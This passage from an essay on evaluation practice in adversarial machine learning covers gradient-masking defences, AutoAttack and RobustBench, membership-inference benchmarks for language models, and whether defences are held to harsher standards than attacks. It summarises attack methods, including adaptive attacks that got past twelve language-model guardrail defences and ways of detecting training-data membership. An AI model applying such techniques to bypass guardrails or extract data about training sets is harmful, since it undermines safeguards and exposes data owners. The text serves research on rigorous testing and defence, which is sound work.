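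One of their techniques works against a defence that rounds every pixel value before the classifier sees the image. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The attacker keeps the rounding when computing the classifier's answer but leaves it out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but accurate enough to guide the attack. A defence that only hides the gradient therefore shouldn't be trusted, as the 2018 survey also warns.

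Nine researchers, including Athalye, Carlini and Papernot, turned such lessons into general advice in the February 2019 preprint *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Suya and colleagues describe it as a set of guidelines for white-box tests, and note that it already included advice to define the threat model properly and run attacks until they stop improving.

By 2020 many inventors of defences were trying to follow this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and two others took thirteen recent defences whose inventors had tested them against adaptive attacks, in the machine-learning sense, and got past all of them. They concluded that each defence needs an attack built for it and that no standard procedure is enough.

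The same year, at ICML, Croce and Hein published something close to a standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn with no settings for the tester to adjust, and an image counts as safe only if none of them succeeds on it. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 unaltered images right. If the first attack fools it on 250 of these, the second on 40 of the rest and the other two on 10 more, its accuracy under attack is 55%. One of the four, Square Attack, uses only the classifier's scores, so hiding the gradient does not protect against it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and nearly always measured a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported.

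RobustBench, the public ranking of image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its rules exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation each time they classify an image, because the standard attacks are unreliable on them. The organisers also accept lower scores for listed models when somebody finds a better attack. This settles part of the disagreement with Tramèr's group. A fixed test makes results comparable and exposes careless evaluations, but passing it is only a minimum requirement, and someone still needs to attack unusual defences by hand.

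The other two rival papers appeared at security conferences in 2022. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to report how many training-set members a membership attack finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members. At USENIX Security, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, by Arp and colleagues, listed ten pitfalls and checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for them. The pitfalls include unsuitable baselines, laboratory-only tests, inappropriate threat models, and "spurious correlations", where a model learns an accidental feature of the data instead of what it is supposed to detect.

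### Which came first

The table matches these sources with the SoK papers that gave similar advice.

| Rule | Outside the format | In an SoK paper | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the threat model | Carlini and colleagues, 2019; Arp and colleagues, 2022 | Sommer and Paxson, 2010 | SoK |
| Distrust hidden gradients | Athalye and colleagues, posted February 2018 | Papernot and colleagues, published April 2018 | about level |
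| Attack a defence with knowledge of it | Athalye and colleagues, 2018; Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Abdullah and colleagues, 2021 | outside |
| Run attacks until they stop improving | Carlini and colleagues, 2019 | Suya and colleagues, 2024 | outside |
| Rank defences on a common test | AutoAttack and RobustBench, 2020 | Li and colleagues, posted 2020, published 2023 | hard to say |
| Report true positives at few false positives | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | Salem and colleagues, 2023 | outside |
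| Use a fair baseline | Arp and colleagues, 2022 | Suya and colleagues, 2024 | outside |
| Compare attacks by time, not steps | – | Suya and colleagues, 2024 | SoK |

Li and colleagues' paper first went online in September 2020, a month before RobustBench, but its first version can't have contained the 2022 leaderboard that people now consult. The two leaderboards also differ in what they list, which is proven accuracy for Li and colleagues and accuracy under attack for RobustBench.

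SoK papers mostly repeated, extended or applied rules that others had written. The exceptions are the oldest paper in the table and a fairly specialised point about running time. But other guidance up to 2020 was almost entirely about testing defences, and SoK papers did a good deal to fill the gap on testing attacks, which Suya's, Meeus's and Du's groups mainly wanted to improve.

The groups that wrote these papers overlapped, so they weren't two rival camps. Papernot co-wrote the 2018 survey, the 2019 guidelines and the 2021 speech paper. The rule about convergence could have reached later researchers through any of these people's papers, talks or reviews, and the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

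The rules aren't always applied together, either. Meeus and colleagues mention Carlini and colleagues' measure, true positives at a low false positive rate, as one of two standard options. Their main comparisons use the other one, AUC, which averages over all thresholds. This is defensible because they wanted to show that attacks were barely better than guessing. But a researcher who used their tables as a template would leave out the measure that matters most to someone facing an accusation.

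### A traceable case: membership tests on language models

The SoK paper by Meeus and colleagues is the most likely to have changed other researchers' experiments, if any did. They identified a specific flaw and named datasets to use instead, and enough time has passed for new papers to respond. In their conclusion, they told researchers to "always include a model-less baseline", such as the word counts they used.

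The SoK openly credits much of this to earlier work. Maini, Papernot and two others had already repeated the warning about dates from Duan's team. Three earlier groups had used or suggested the random split of the Pile. Carlini and others had planted made-up sequences in the training data of small language models in 2019, and several groups had already tested attacks on fine-tuned models. The comparison of papers from just before and just after the training cut-off was the SoK's own proposal, as was the list of recommended benchmarks, which gives the benefits and drawbacks of each.

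Researchers were already using a cleaner dataset before the SoK paper. Its literature table contains eight new attacks from 2024 that their inventors had tested on WikiMIA or similar Wikipedia data, where members and non-members turned out to be separable by date. Five of the eight were also tested on MIMIR, a fairer dataset that Duan's team had built from a random split, but the researchers still reported the more flattering Wikipedia results alongside. The SoK paper was useful because it gave readers and reviewers a reason to disregard those results.

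An arXiv search for papers posted since June 2025 on membership inference against language models, using the phrases "distribution shift" and "blind baseline", returned five papers. People who use those phrases already know about the problem, so this small sample is strongly biased and probably overstates how common the remedies are. It also can't be used to compare the two communities, since both post on arXiv.

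Two of the five provide new benchmarks:

- Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, use OLMo 2, a family of models whose whole training process is public. They match members with non-members on three characteristics and search the training data to remove non-members that appear there. They cover three stages of training, and they add a second version in which the two groups deliberately do not match. With both versions, a researcher can see how much an attack's score owes to the mismatch.
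- *CheckMIABench* (2026) offers cleaner splits for two families of open models and uses blind baselines to check that members and non-members can't be told apart without the model. Its introduction describes a case in which such a baseline found 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than the best attack proposed on that benchmark.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) keeps the older collections but warns that their dates may produce misleading results. Its stated reason for keeping them is that OpenAI does not publish its training data, so they are among the only benchmarks that work for its closed models. A footnote says that WikiMIA-24, a newer edition, probably has the same weakness because it only moves the cut-off date. The warning doesn't indicate how much of the score is reliable.

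The remaining two papers are weak evidence either way. *G-Drift MIA* cites the SoK paper and Duan's paper, but that doesn't show that they changed how it tests its attack. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses a different kind of control. It sorts texts into five groups by how hard they are for a reference model to predict, and reports that members give a stronger signal than non-members in all five. In the easiest group, the average is 0.312 for members and 0.041 for non-members. This makes it unlikely that difficulty explains the result, but the control would not detect any difference in date or formatting between members and non-members.

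Several papers share credit for the remedy. *CheckMIABench* cites Das and colleagues, and Maini and Suri, on how difficult it is to build a correct benchmark. Das, Zhang and Tramèr used the term "blind baseline", while Meeus and colleagues wrote "model-less baseline". Finding the first term in later work is not good evidence of influence, because the search used that phrase. The SoK paper and the paper by Das and colleagues also came out together, so their effects can't be separated. Some researchers now build the tests both groups wanted, and some still use the old collections for lack of anything better.

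### Do defences face a harder test than attacks?

Zhang argues that the field holds defences to a higher standard than attacks. An attack can count as successful if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but a defence has to work on many models and datasets, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slow, inaccurate or unfair. Zhang cites the SoK papers by Suya's and Meeus's groups as evidence that the field accepts weak tests in attack papers.

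Zhang reads Suya and colleagues rather loosely, attributing to them complaints about "non-adaptive evaluation" and "cherry-picked threat models" when their main complaints are about unequal information, fixed numbers of steps and easy settings. This does not damage Zhang's argument much, because those problems can also make an attack paper look better than it should.

Zhang links the unequal tests to unequal rewards. Each new language model gives attackers something new to break, and one successful attack is often enough for a paper. Inventors of a defence can only show that it withstood the attacks tried so far, and a later attack may break it. Defending can also take more work than attacking. Researchers can read a neural network's secrets from a chip's physical signals with fairly accessible laboratory equipment, but protecting the chip may require redesigning it. Companies may also keep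 good defences secret.

The stricter standard looks justified for language-model guardrails. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Zhang considers two objections to the wider call for more work on defences. One is that the field may still need attacks more, because nobody can defend a system before understanding how it fails, and premature defences may mislead people. Zhang accepts this for young subjects but points out that researchers have studied adversarial examples and membership inference for years. If the emphasis on attacks were a passing phase, the gap between attacks and defences should have narrowed as the field matured, but in the citations Zhang counted it widened from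 2017 to 2022. This reply is only as reliable as those citation counts, which a single long survey can skew.

The other objection is that published defences already exist but are too slow, costly or awkward to install, so the money should go to engineering. Zhang accepts that this may be true in some areas, and widens the proposal to include deploying defences and maintaining benchmarks. But if the working defences exist only inside companies, outsiders can't examine them or build on them.

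Neither objection applies to the unequal standard itself, and there is a good case for keeping part of it. Claiming that a defence works is a bigger claim than claiming that an attack does, and lowering the standard for defences would leave users less safe.

The case for leniency towards attack papers is much weaker, because most of them also make general claims that a single success can't support, such as that an attack beats its predecessors or that language models memorise their training data. A paper reporting that a new membership attack reaches an AUC of 0.74 on real models should include a baseline, just as a paper proposing a filter should test it against an informed attacker. Zhang does not say how conferences should change their incentives and lists this as a limitation.
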